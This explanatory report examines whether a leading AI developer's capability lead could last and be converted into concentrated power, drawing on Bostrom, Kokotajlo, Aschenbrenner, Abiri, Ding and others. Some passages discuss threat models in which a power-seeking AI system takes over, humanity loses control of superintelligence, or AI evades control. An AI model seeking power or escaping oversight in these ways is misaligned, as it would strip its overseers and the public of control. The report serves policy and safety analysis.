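# How large and how lasting a leading AI developer's capability lead is, and whether it could concentrate power

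## What a capability lead is and how it could concentrate power

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and at any moment one of them is somewhat ahead of the rest. A capability lead is the distance between the most capable developer or state and the next one. In most technologies, a lead of a few months has mainly commercial effects, but in AI the effects may be wider because the systems can do a growing range of human work, including military work and research on AI itself. Some researchers and company leaders think that whoever is ahead at the right moment could stay ahead for good. Others expect the lead to gradually disappear, as technological leads usually have.

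Frontier developers are companies (such as OpenAI and Anthropic) or state projects that build AI models at or near the best capability yet reached. A model is the trained system, and compute is the computing power available for training, running and experimenting with models. California's SB 53 (2025) instead defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. This threshold measures the computation used to train a model rather than the model's capability, so a developer that reached the frontier with less compute would fall outside the definition. The legislature seems to have foreseen this problem, since it ordered a state department to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

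### Who is ahead of whom

A company that is ahead of its rivals gains customers and revenue. If it is known to be leading, it also attracts talent and investment, as the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo points out in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). But the company still answers to a government. In 2026 the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's model Claude Fable by putting export controls on it, as the blog post *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) recounts.

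When a state is ahead of other states, the military balance and the terms that other countries have to accept are at stake. States mostly lead through their companies, but a state's lead can be much longer than its top company's. If two American companies are three weeks apart and the best Chinese developer is eight months behind both, the United States leads by about eight months, while its top company leads by only three weeks.

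A small group, such as a company's executives or a circle of officials, can also have a lead over its own government and public. This lead is the difference between the models the group can use and those available to everyone else, including the legislators, judges and journalists who would have to restrain it. The group doesn't need to be ahead of its rivals, because two companies with equally capable models could both keep their best ones to themselves.

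A lead in technology can turn into a lead in political power. Kokotajlo reports that Paul Christiano, the AI researcher he had been arguing with, accepted that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a corporation could do anything similar. Kokotajlo answered that he had always imagined a corporation taking over the US government through lobbying and activism backed by better technology, rather than fighting it.

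### Lag, capability gap and compute advantage

A lead can be measured as a lag, which is how many months after the leader a follower reaches the same capability, or as a capability gap, which is the difference in performance at one moment. The research group Epoch AI has reported both for open-weight models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) anyone can download. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The average gap on Epoch's index of model capability was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

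The two measures are connected. A follower with a lag of four months stands today where the leader stood four months ago, so the gap between them is whatever the leader has gained since:

capability gap = pace of progress × lag

Epoch's figures imply a pace of roughly 2 points a month. If the leader sped up to 4 points a month and the follower stayed four months behind, the gap would grow from 8 points to 16. If instead the gap stayed at 8 points, the lag would shrink to two months. A lead can therefore grow in points without growing in months.

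It is easy to confuse a lead counted in unshared ideas with a lead counted in clock time, and Kokotajlo has described making this mistake himself. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he argued that if AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster than it was in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 3 years (at the slower speed) or 0.3 years (at the faster) would be worth 30 years of industrial progress. His later review keeps that comparison but, because of this confusion, withdraws a step about how easily a project could hold on to such a lead. If two identical cars accelerate up a motorway ramp three seconds apart, the distance between them (the lead in ideas) grows, but they are still three seconds apart at the top. If most of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind behind both cars, as it would if 90% of the leading project's new ideas came from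 public research, the distance grows only slightly and the time between them shrinks a great deal. Researchers disagree about how much of AI progress comes from shared sources like this, especially once AI systems do the research.

A compute advantage, which means having more computing power than others, is different from a capability lead. Compute is an input to capability, and one developer can have far more of it than another even when their models are close in capability. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, cites an estimate that Huawei's chip output in 2026 will be 4% of NVIDIA's, measured by processing performance, but it puts American models "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers, attributes the small gap to their talent, evasion of US export controls, and distillation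 (training one model on another's outputs). It expects the compute advantage to matter eventually, because more chips allow more experiments.

Compute also matters after training. If two developers have equally good models, the one with ten times as many chips can run about ten times as many copies. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, therefore tracks how good each economy's AI is separately from how widely the economy uses it and how much hardware there is to run it.

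### Models that the public cannot use

Public indexes mostly compare released models, and a developer's best model is often one it has not released. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call the use of AI systems within the companies that develop them "internal deployment", and they expect the most advanced future systems to be used there first. Developers have already held back advanced models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it kept another model unreleased for some months, one that had performed at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition (Acharya and Delaney, *The Hidden AI Frontier*). Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026. Selected partners received a preview in April, but the public still could not use the model four months after internal use began.

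Delays like these distort lags measured by release date. If a leader waits four months to release its models and a follower waits one, the measured lag will be three months shorter than the real one.

When a company delays releasing a model, the small group inside it with access gains a lead over the public. *Beware delaying public deployment* objects for this reason to holding models back while development and internal use continue at full speed. It concedes that rivals can use a public model in their own research or train on its outputs, which reduces the leader's lead over them. Delaying release therefore protects the company's lead over competitors, but also prolongs its employees' advantage over everyone else, whether or not the company intends it.

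SB 53 partly covers developers' internal use of their models. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model, but the law defines deployment as making the model available to a third party, so purely internal use does not trigger the report. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must still assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries to a state office, by default every three months. The law's list of catastrophic risks covers AI that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. It does not specifically include people deliberately using a model to gain power over others.

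### Decisive advantage and concentrated power

The most extreme possible result of a lead is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It is a superiority, in technology and other respects, so great that its holder could achieve "complete world domination". The holder might still be too cautious or scrupulous to try, or might try and fail.

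*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first post in a series on possible routes to domination, uses a narrower definition that is easier to apply: the unilateral ability, and the plausible political will, to stop all others from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. Because the definition includes will, whether a technology gives a decisive advantage depends partly on who has it. A bioweapon that killed nearly everyone except a few immune people might be decisive for a terrorist group but not for a democracy, which would never use it.

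The early Cold War shows why both ability and will matter. For some years only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war, but Eisenhower recoiled from the expected death toll, and the opportunity shrank as the Soviet Union acquired bombers and then missiles. Participants in Katja Grace's reading group *Superintelligence 7* (2014) disagreed about how good the opportunity had been. One thought that an early attack on Soviet cities could have given the United States world dominance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that a few more ruined cities would not have crippled it.

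Power can become dangerously concentrated well short of world domination. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. It counts concentration as extreme when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A capability lead bears most directly on whether an actor can acquire that much power. But a company could lead for years without disempowering anyone, and a group could acquire power without a research lead, for instance by hacking or seizing someone else's systems.

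According to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, no country today earns more than a quarter of world GDP, and no company earns as much as 1%. The profile describes how AI could change that if its owners seized existing institutions, or grew rich enough to ignore them, while interfering with other people's ability to see what was happening and organise against it. Even after a successful coup in one country, a few people would still be far from making all the important decisions worldwide.

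### Duration against conversion time

The conversion time is how long the holder of a lead needs to turn it into an advantage that survives the loss of the lead. A lead matters for lasting power only if it lasts longer than the conversion time, or if its holder can use it to stop others from catching up.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and needs three months to convert that lead into power. Conversion could be this fast if, perhaps, the developer can use its models to quickly gain control of institutions that latecomers cannot win back. The developer would then finish three months before the rival reaches the same capability, and the rival's catching up would no longer matter much.

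Suppose instead that conversion takes three years, because it requires factories, power stations and customers. The rival matches the leader's original models after six months, when conversion still has two and a half years to go. By then the leader may have newer models and still be six months ahead, but it has to keep renewing that lead for the whole three years. A six-month lag can persist for a decade or vanish by next spring, so its size alone doesn't show whether the lead will last long enough.

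In the slow case, a six-month lead can still be enough for a three-year conversion if the leader uses those six months to stop its rivals from catching up. A company might lobby for rules that keep competitors out, while a state could use threats or force. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which the holder of a decisive strategic advantage stops all other AI programmes this way, and so makes its dominance permanent.

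How long it takes to turn a capability lead into power depends on the route. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* asks how long an actor would have to control a superintelligent system (one far beyond human ability) for each route to work, such as whether a few hours would be enough for a rogue employee, or a few days for the leaders of a military coup. Economic routes are slower, but a lead may grow along the way. Sytsma distinguishes a temporary first-mover advantage from a decisive economic advantage, in which growth and reinvestment widen the leader's margin until no feasible policy lets the follower restore the balance in time to matter.

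An estimate of the overall risk then has three factors:

risk of lasting dominance = chance of a large enough lead × chance that it lasts long enough, given its size × chance that the holder tries to convert it and succeeds, given both

In a hypothetical case, the chance of a large enough lead is 50% and the chance of a successful attempt is 20%. If converting the lead into power takes three months, the lead might have an 80% chance of lasting long enough, which makes the overall risk 8%. If conversion takes three years, that chance might be 5%, and the risk is 0.5%. Two people who disagree only about conversion time can therefore reach risk estimates that differ by a factor of 16. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and they affect one another. When progress is faster, each month of lag means a larger capability gap, and a larger gap may shorten the conversion.

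Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. Under the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence gains overwhelming power over all others. Under the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of superintelligence, whoever builds it. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work but doesn't let anyone prevail over everyone else. On a further view, which Sytsma traces to the economics of technological change, rivals invest and imitate, so early leads erode and the main uncertainty is how fast.

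## The case that a lead of months could be decisive

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives a reason why followers might not have time to erode an early lead. He compares the lag between the two most advanced projects with the length of the takeoff, the time AI takes to go from human level to far beyond it. If the takeoff is shorter than the lag, the leader finishes its takeoff before the next project starts its own.

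### Lags and takeoffs

To get a sense of likely lags, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop.

| Technology | Approximate lag of the second country |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 60 months |

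The second country was often this far behind even with help from spies and public information. In Bostrom's terms, a fast takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, and a slow one lasts years or decades. He therefore thinks it highly unlikely that two projects would go through a fast takeoff at the same time, and highly likely that several would go through a slow one together. In a takeoff of intermediate length, there could be one project or several.

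Six cases are a weak basis for predicting lags in AI, especially as all six required new weapons or rockets. Bostrom suggests that mathematical inventions may be a closer match, because they need no new physical infrastructure. By the early 1970s, British government cryptographers knew the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Academics discovered the same ideas in 1976 and 1978, so the British lead lasted several years even though the secret consisted only of ideas.

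Two projects can also go through a takeoff at the same time and still end up with very different capabilities. In Bostrom's example, the leader is six months ahead and the takeoff lasts a year. A project takes nine months to go from human level to a crossover point, where the AI system contributes more to its own improvement than its developers and the outside world do. Strong superintelligence takes three more months. The leader gets there in month 12, while the follower doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. The lag is still six months, but the capability gap has become enormous. Bostrom thinks the leader would then have a decisive strategic advantage and could disable its rivals. On these numbers, it would have six months to do so before the follower completes its own takeoff in month 18.

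The example depends heavily on how short the last stage, after the crossover, is. If that stage took three years instead of three months, the follower would be five-sixths of the way through it when the leader finished. Katja Grace argued in her reading group that before the crossover, most of the leader's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which is therefore probably improving at a similar speed. A large gap would then have to open after the crossover, and quickly.

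Followers might also shorten the lag by copying. Bostrom accepts that imitation usually helps them, but he says a project that is too far behind may be unable to use the leader's discoveries, much as a racing cyclist who falls too far back loses the shelter of the riders in front. Even a project that can watch the leader closely might need many months to switch to a better approach. A participant in Grace's group asked why a rival with access to the leader's code couldn't simply run it. Another replied that the rival might be slow to accept that its own approach was losing, or might have different computers from those the code was written for. These obstacles would delay a well-funded rival, but probably not by many months once it had the code.

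### Keeping a lead while everyone speeds up

Many researchers expect a slower takeoff than Bostrom had in mind, with many projects improving together. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a single project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage. He put the chance of this at 30% or more, even on Christiano's assumption that progress would be 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution.

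The first step of his argument is that 30 years of industrial progress has often been enough for military dominance. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could probably have defeated the whole world of 1910. A reader objected that this Germany would soon have run out of fuel, since the industries of 1910 couldn't have supplied its army. Better technology may help little without the industry to support it.

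If 30 years is the right threshold, a six-month lead meets it only if progress is 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, and a four-month lead only if it is 90 times as fast. In his own sketch of a takeoff, Kokotajlo values six months at 15 to 150 years, but at the speeds he assumes it would be 5 to 50. A lead of months therefore meets his threshold only near the top of his range.

The second step is to explain how one project could get so far ahead of everybody else. Christiano had argued in Grace's group that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Kokotajlo replied to this kind of objection with a simple model in which projects discover ideas and either publish them or keep them secret. Suppose that 1,000 ideas are public, the leader has 100 secret ones and the second project has 60. The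 leader can use 1,100 ideas and its rival 1,060, so the leader has more than anyone else even though the rest of the world discovers far more in total.

For this to work, the leader has to keep its secrets for years. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because they depend on people and institutions that change slowly. He noted that the Soviet Union needed four more years to build a bomb even though its spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. Britain tried and failed to stop its early industrial technology from spreading, but he thought a whole economy leaks much more than a single AI project. Bostrom adds that a project run by AI systems might leak even less, since it would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire or bribe.

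Secrecy can also be expensive, because a project that doesn't sell its inventions loses income, and in a fast-growing economy its backers may soon be poor compared with its competitors' backers. Kokotajlo answered that AI companies can survive for years on money from investors or a parent company. A company can also sell access to an AI system while hiding how it works, though this gives rivals outputs to train on. A government could fund a secret project by taxing the growing economy.

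The most damaging criticism came from Kokotajlo himself, who said he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he concluded that a leader producing only a small share of progress would find keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century. A commenter thought the original post's central claim still held, but Kokotajlo replied that the corrected argument supported nearly the opposite conclusion, because a decisive advantage is unlikely when progress is spread over many projects.

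Kokotajlo did not give up the possibility altogether. He thought that if a single company did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough for it to dominate. Another commenter asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo answered that it might. If so, a leader could become more dangerous even as its lead in months shrank.

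### The claim about months, and a forecast for 2025–26

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case most directly in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a country the kind of military superiority the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. He thinks "mere months" could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement, because a few months could then separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. He suggests that the first superhuman systems might be decisive even before their owner deploys them widely, for instance if they could shut down other countries' armed forces by hacking.

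Aschenbrenner doesn't expect the United States to keep such a lead by default. In his view, American companies protected their research so badly that China could easily steal it. Someone might be able to explain the main algorithmic secrets behind a model in an hour-long call, and a thief with the model weights would not need those secrets. China could use a stolen model that can do AI research to start its own intelligence explosion, and might overtake the United States if it took fewer precautions. His argument therefore depends on much better security than the companies had when he wrote. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later check of his forecasts, found him more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. It contrasts the security response he expected with the commercial deals and looser export controls that followed.

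Anthropic had made a similar forecast a year earlier, in a pitch to investors that the news site TechCrunch reported. Amadori and colleagues quote the company as believing that whoever trained the best models of 2025–26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Anthropic was trying to raise money, so it had a reason to stress the rewards of being early. It also referred to companies in the plural, so the forecast could mean that newcomers would be unable to join a small group of leaders, which is a weaker claim than one company leaving all the others behind.

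By December 2026, neither version had clearly come true. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months between open-weight models and the best closed models in 2026, so developers were still catching up quickly. Anthropic seems to have expected this to continue. In March 2026, Fortune's *Anthropic says testing Mythos powerful new AI model after data leak* (2026) quoted a leaked draft in which the company described its new model as far ahead of all others in cyber capabilities, but also predicted a wave of models able to exploit software vulnerabilities.

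The forecast could still come true, since it was about the generations of models after 2025–26. Public comparisons also miss models that companies haven't released. But if followers were already becoming unable to catch up, their lags should be getting longer with each generation, and an average lag of four months is short for a lead that is supposed to be impossible to close.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later made a more cautious version of the argument about countries. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO says limiting China's access to AI chips is existentially important* quotes his view that, if China cannot get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies will have the most powerful models, at least for a time. He wrote that it was unclear whether this would last, but that it might, because AI systems can eventually help build smarter ones, which could make a temporary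 lead durable. This lead would come from a shortage of chips in China, so it could survive even if Chinese developers learned all the American methods.

### What has to be true

The argument needs five premises:

1. Progress accelerates, so that a lag of a few months becomes a very large capability gap. This depends on how much automated AI research speeds up progress, and on whether a shortage of compute holds it back.
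2. The leader keeps the gains to itself. Distillation, open releases, theft and departing researchers could all pass them on to followers.
3. The resulting abilities are general. A system that is excellent at AI research must also be able to produce wealth, weapons or political influence, and each of these has its own obstacles outside the computer.
4. The leader acts in time. It has to recognise its advantage, be willing to use it, and finish before a follower becomes strong enough to resist.
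5. Others cannot stop the leader, whether they are its own government, rival states or a coalition of competitors.

Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance that the whole argument holds at about 17%. That could still be an alarming risk, but it is much too low to justify predicting that the leader will win.

The argument depends mostly on its first two premises. Without acceleration, a six-month lead amounts to six months of ordinary progress, which has rarely been enough to dominate anyone. If progress accelerates but the gains spread, the followers speed up too, and the leader has little time to use its advantage. Kokotajlo's correction weakens the second premise most, because it shows that a leader that depends mainly on public research will lose much of its lead in time even if nobody steals its secrets.

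The atomic bomb is a difficult case for the fourth premise, because the United States did not turn its 49-month lead into lasting control. Bostrom writes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann were among those who advocated launching or threatening a first strike. In 1946 the United States instead proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected it because the Soviet Union could easily have been outvoted.

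Bostrom gives several reasons why a group might hesitate to seize power. One is that its members couldn't trust each other afterwards. If 60 people out of 100 can shut out the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can later shut out the remaining 25, and so on, so everyone may be safer keeping to the existing rules. A single AI system would not have this problem. Another reason is that war does great damage, but Bostrom thinks a leader would be more tempted if it could disarm every other country at the press of a button without hurting anybody. His argument holds only if the capability gap is much larger than the one the atomic bomb created, so the fourth premise depends on the first.

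On the fifth premise, Bostrom expected governments to try to take over any project that seemed close to a takeoff, although he thought intelligence agencies might fail to notice one. They seem less likely to miss one entirely now that the US government has used export controls to delay a model's release. But a government that takes over the leading project also gains its lead, and might use it against other states. Competitors could respond by pooling their research and refusing to share it with the leader. Kokotajlo doubted this would work well, because he thought AI progress depended on a few very talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself become the leading project.

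### Wanting to lead and fearing any leader

People who accept most of these premises give opposite advice, largely because they disagree about whether anyone can control a superintelligent system. Amadori and colleagues point out that the dominance and extinction doctrines mostly agree about how fast AI will progress and how powerful it will become. Who builds the system matters a great deal if the builders can keep control of it, but if they can't, the country that gets there first loses along with everyone else.

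Aschenbrenner is fairly optimistic that AI can be controlled, but he fears that a dictatorship with superintelligence would become permanent, because an obedient robotic army and police force would remove the risk of a coup or rebellion. He therefore wants the United States and its allies to be well ahead. A large lead would also give them time to work on safety, for example by pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. He thinks a two-year lead would be healthy for this purpose, while a two-month lead would leave no margin. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it could offer its rivals a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs if they accepted limits on dangerous technology.

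In 2019, Kokotajlo mainly feared that the leading project's AI system, rather than the people running it, would take over. *The polarity problem* applies Bostrom's reasoning about projects to AI systems: if the first power-seeking system gains power quickly compared with the lag before the next one appears, it will probably prevent the others from becoming a threat. A larger lead for the home country protects against this only if its developers use the extra time to make their systems safe. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, whose plan *AI 2040* recommends delaying superintelligence. Under the plan, which he discussed with Lawfare in 2026, the United States and China would make their AI research highly transparent to each other so that neither feels forced to race.

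Others fear the people who control the technology, even if it works as intended. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system uses it against their own government. An engineer with hidden access to the system might be able to do this, so a democracy that won the international race could still be overthrown from within.

Aschenbrenner thinks agreements to slow down would be very unstable, at least early on, because a country that secretly broke one could gain a decisive lead within months. He also expects countries that are behind to have strong incentives to disable the leader's computing clusters before it becomes too powerful to attack. These dangers depend on what governments believe about short leads, so they could arise even if a lead of months would not be decisive.

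## The case that leads fade or do not become power

People who doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive make two independent claims. One is that followers catch up before the leader can do much with its advantage. The other is that the best model brings little power until a whole economy or army has learned to use it, which usually takes decades.

### Catching up is easier than leading

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work, could dominate the others. They imagine AI progress as numbered levels. A country's advantage may grow gradually with its lead, whereas people who want to race seem to assume that at some level, AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over anyone even one level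 behind. If the advantage grows gradually, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. A lead of 15 levels would be two and a half years if each level took two months, but less than four months if each took a week.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it would be hard to get that far ahead. Extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so the leader spends more on its next improvement than a follower spends repeating the last one. Followers can also train on the leader's outputs or steal its model weights, and a state that feared being left far behind might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't consider these arguments conclusive. For instance, better security could prevent theft, and AI systems that invent more efficient training methods could offset the diminishing returns.

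They use a simple game to show what their doubts imply for governments. Under the usual argument for racing, a country gets 4 points if it races alone, 3 if neither side races and 0 if only its rival races. If both race, each gets 2, which the authors cut to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe. With these payoffs, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Because the authors doubt that the winner could dominate, they also lower the reward for racing alone from 4 to 3. A country then gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, but it still does better by racing if its rival races. The authors mean only the order of the payoffs to matter, and a reduction to 3.5 would have left racing as the better choice in every case.

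In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) criticises governments that weaken safety rules to win an AI race. This policy makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, which he calls the "durable lead assumption". Supporters of the assumption point out that frontier data centres cost billions, that export controls keep advanced chips from rivals, and that switching platforms is expensive for customers.

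Abiri replies that American leads have shrunk despite these advantages. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 compared with China's $9.3 billion. Yet on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. During 2024, the gap on a general-knowledge exam called MMLU fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3, and the gap on a mathematics test fell from 24.3 to 1.6.

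One reason leads fade is that matching an earlier model quickly becomes cheaper. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022. Abiri also cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which matched a leading OpenAI model and reported a training cost of $6 million, compared with roughly $100 million for its American competitors. He notes, however, that DeepSeek's total development costs were probably much higher.

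The exam results are weaker evidence than they look because no model can score more than 100%. Once the leader is close to full marks, the gap shrinks as followers improve, even if the leader is still pulling ahead on harder work. Abiri also accepts that sacrificing regulation might be rational if a single year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits. His figures make it less likely that a lead will last many years, but they can't rule out a developer quickly turning a lead into power.

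People who expect an intelligence explosion raise the more basic objection that past technologies did not improve themselves. If AI systems do, the leader's next step could be easier than its last, and the rate at which followers caught up in 2024 would be a poor guide to how fast they would catch up later.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even an intelligence explosion might not give any country a decisive advantage, because developing AI so quickly makes it more likely that humans will lose control of it. This is a good reason for a government not to race, but it doesn't show that the lead would fade. It shows only that an AI system might end up with the power instead of the government that built it.

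### When spending buys a lasting advantage

A lead can fade on one measure of performance and grow on another, even when both measure the same ability. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show this in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* by comparing a developer that increases its training spending exponentially with one that spends the same amount every year. They call the fixed-budget developer's models "meek", after the biblical line about the meek inheriting the earth.

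Even the fixed budget buys more each year. In the authors' illustration, chips deliver 1.36 times as much computation per dollar each year, and better algorithms and data make that computation 2.8 times as useful. The frontier developer also triples its spending. Effective compute, which counts these improvements as well as the raw amount of computation, therefore grows at two speeds:

fixed budget: 1.36 × 2.8 ≈ 3.8 times a year

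growing budget: 1.36 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 11.4 times a year

After ten years, the frontier developer has about 59,000 times as much effective compute as the other. Whether this still matters depends on how performance, P, rises with compute. If both start with compute C₀ and their compute grows by factors of a and b each year, with b larger than a, the gap after t years is:

gap = P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

A measure is "meek" if this gap always shrinks towards zero in the long run, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Any measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach the same limit and the frontier developer just gets close to it sooner.

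A measure without an upper limit is usually mighty. The exception is a measure that grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, log log C, which itself rises by only about 0.7 when compute is squared. This result assumes that the measure's growth eventually follows a regular pattern. Taking the logarithm once turns exponential growth in compute into a straight line, and the frontier developer's line is steeper. At these growth rates, the ratio between the two lines settles at about 1.8. Taking the logarithm again turns this ratio into a difference, so the gap in log log C settles at about 0.6. This makes log log C the dividing line between measures on which a lead fades and measures on which it lasts.

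The error rate on a test shows how much the choice of measure matters. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving it takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. If both developers start with an error rate of 10%, their growth rates imply the following:

| Years | Errors, fixed budget | Errors, growing budget | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1 |
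| 4 | 4.4% | 2.2% | 2.2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.3% | 0.24% | 1.0 | 5 |
| 20 | 0.16% | 0.0055% | 0.16 | 30 |

After 20 years, a user who asks single questions would hardly notice the difference between the fixed-budget model and the frontier model. But in a project that fails if any one of 1,000 steps goes wrong, the fixed-budget model would succeed about 20% of the time and the frontier model about 95%. The gap in test scores closes because scores have an upper limit, but the frontier developer keeps pulling ahead in the number of steps its model can complete without a mistake, which has no limit.

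Other abilities can be measured in both ways too. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a stronger chess program has almost no further advantage against humans, although it still beats weaker programs. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that models complete half the time. In the trend the paper uses, this length doubles every seven months. A developer with a fixed budget would progress at about 55% of that speed, doubling every 13 months, and would fall further behind. But its success rate on one-hour tasks would eventually catch up.

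This result can therefore support either side, depending on which abilities confer power. Some dangerous abilities matter mainly once a model crosses a threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Developers with small budgets will eventually cross the same threshold, so the leader can't keep that power to itself. But an attacker may also benefit from hitting more targets or adapting faster than the defenders, and these advantages may have no upper limit. In some contests, the better model wins everything even if it is barely better. The framework doesn't cover such contests, though they may include some of the most important military ones.

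The result is also about the long run. In the table, the gap in error rates first widens to about 2 percentage points and takes years to close. That could be enough time for a leader that needs only months to turn its lead into power. Fogelson and colleagues also assume that everyone benefits from the same algorithmic progress. A leader that keeps its methods secret would slow its followers, but they would still eventually catch up on measures with an upper limit, as long as some progress is shared.

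A developer can also fall further behind in time while the gap in scores closes. After ten years, the fixed-budget developer would be four and a half years behind the frontier developer. Most serious rivals don't have fixed budgets, though. A rival that started with a third of the leader's effective compute and, like the leader, tripled its spending every year would stay roughly five months behind. The paper concludes that export controls can sustain a lasting gap in abilities that have no upper limit, but can only delay a rival in abilities that have one.

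### Having the best model and using it widely

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that being first matters as much as most governments think. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the country that benefits most from a general-purpose technology is the one that spreads it through its whole economy fastest, even if somebody else invented it. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed the book in a roundtable, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which includes his response. Nearly every industry can use a general-purpose technology such as electricity, and Ding thinks the standard view, that a country rises by dominating the most important new industries, overlooks this. Spreading the technology takes education and training that produce a large number of ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant scientists. The gains in productivity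 often take decades to arrive.

Japan is one of his main cases. In the 1980s, Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and other advanced industries, and many people expected Japan to overtake the United States. By the early 1990s, Japan's economy was 71% as large as the American one. But computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s. Japan's service industries used them less, and its challenge to the United States faded.

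Another reviewer, David Kang, thinks the explanation is simpler. Japan had a much smaller population, so it could have matched the American economy only by producing far more per person, and its governments failed to carry out needed reforms. Ding responds that Japan was a serious challenger on measures that combine an economy's size with its efficiency. Although the case can't establish how much of Japan's decline was due to slow adoption of computers, it shows that a country can lead several of the world's most advanced industries without gaining lasting economic leadership.

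Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. The two computer scientists call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and expect it to transform society, but over decades. Narayanan's slides on the paper distinguish inventing a method, such as large language models, from developing products and from the slower process of people and organisations adopting and adapting to them. Factory owners, for example, gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned their factories around electricity.

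If AI spreads in the same way, a company with a six-month lead in models would be six months ahead in only the first stage of a process that takes decades. Its rivals would have most of those decades to build comparable models, and might use them better.

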